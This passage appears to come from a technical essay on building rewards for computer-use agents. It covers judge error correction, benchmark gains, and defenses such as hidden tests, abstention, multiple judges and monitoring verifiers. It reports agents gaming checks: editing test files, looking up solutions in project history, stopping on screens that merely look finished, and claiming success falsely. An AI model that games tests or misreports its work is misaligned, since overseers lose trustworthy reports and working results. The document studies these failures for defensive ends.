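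Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, tried to correct for a judge's errors. They measured the error rates of a final-screenshot judge on separate tasks and replaced its verdict v, which is 1 or 0, with

> (v − a) / (1 − a − b)

On average, this gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With the OSWorld screenshot judge's rates from above, an accepted attempt would earn 1.53 and a rejected one −0.59.

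| Benchmark | Before training | Judge's verdict as reward | Corrected verdict as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

The correction doesn't stop an agent from exploiting the judge, because a failure that the judge accepts still gets the same reward as a success that it accepts. The correction only shifts and rescales the reward, which in theory leaves the best behavior unchanged. The gains therefore probably come from how the training algorithm handles rewards of different sizes. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that the error rates may change as the agent improves and reaches different screens.

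The same formula would be more useful for setting the rewards for an agent's reports. If the reward for claiming success were the corrected verdict, it would average exactly p. A developer who gave a reward of 0.5 for admitting failure would then set the threshold for claiming success at 50%, although the agent could still get that 0.5 by giving up at once.

### What an imperfect check may select for

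If an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, the OSWorld screenshot judge would accept about 15 successes and 22 failures. Training on those verdicts would then reinforce whatever the accepted failures have in common. The agent might learn to stop on a screen that looks finished if the judge relies on the last screenshot, or to describe the result confidently if the judge is also given the agent's reasoning.

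*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a simulated robot that had to assemble a nut learned only from a vision model's verdicts. Its reward kept rising, but it never completed the task.

State-based rewards can also reinforce the wrong behavior. If the harness saves the document for the agent, as *OSWorld*'s can, the agent has no reason to learn to save before reporting "saved". Partial credit raises a similar problem. Wei and colleagues did not train an agent on *OpenComputer*, but they propose using the share of passed checks as a reward. GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of the tasks and had an average reward of 88.4%, so its failed attempts scored about 63% on average. With this reward, an order with the right batteries and the wrong address could get most of the reward, even if the agent reported it as correct.

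The best measurements of agents exploiting a check come from coding. Before defenses were added, *LEGO-RL* (2026) found agents editing test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%, and looking for the solution in the project's history at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%. In 2.5% of cases, the grading program applied the reference solution, so an agent could do nothing, report success and receive full marks.

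### Making the reward harder to exploit

Hiding the evaluation materials from the agent prevents the most direct shortcuts. *LEGO-RL* withholds the tests until grading and reverses any changes to them, and *WebAnything* hides the expected answers. Hiding materials doesn't help when the judge's evidence comes from a screen the agent controls.

Abstention keeps unsupported verdicts out of the reward, but its effect depends on the reward assigned to it. The calculation above treats an abstention as a rejection. If the reward were 0 instead, the inspecting verifier would rarely penalize a true claim, since it abstained on nearly all the successes it failed to accept on OSWorld. A developer could then set c = 5, which would put the threshold at about 85%. With c = 0.3, however, the threshold would fall from 16% to 8%, because the agent would not be penalized for failures on which the verifier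 abstains. An agent might also learn to leave results that the verifier can't check.

Using several sources of evidence makes it harder to satisfy the reward with a convincing screen alone. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes three other approaches:

- ZeroGUI asks a judge several times and accepts an attempt only if all the verdicts agree.
- WebRL trains its judge on the agent's own recent attempts, so that the judge sees the kinds of behavior that training produces.
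- SmartSnap trains the agent to collect screenshots that prove its work, in addition to completing the task.

SmartSnap comes closest to training the report itself. To report the battery order, the agent would have to open it and show its contents, not just write "order placed". But the agent chooses the screenshots, so a judge may never see the duplicate order or the newsletter subscription. According to the survey, keeping judges reliable when an agent trains against them for a long time is an open problem.

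A developer can also keep one verifier out of the reward and use it only to monitor training, as Wan and colleagues did with the official checkers. If the judge that provides the reward passes more and more attempts that the other verifier rejects, the agent is probably learning to satisfy the judge. To monitor reports the same way, the developer would track how many claims of success the second verifier contradicts, which is easy when agents give an explicit status in their answers.
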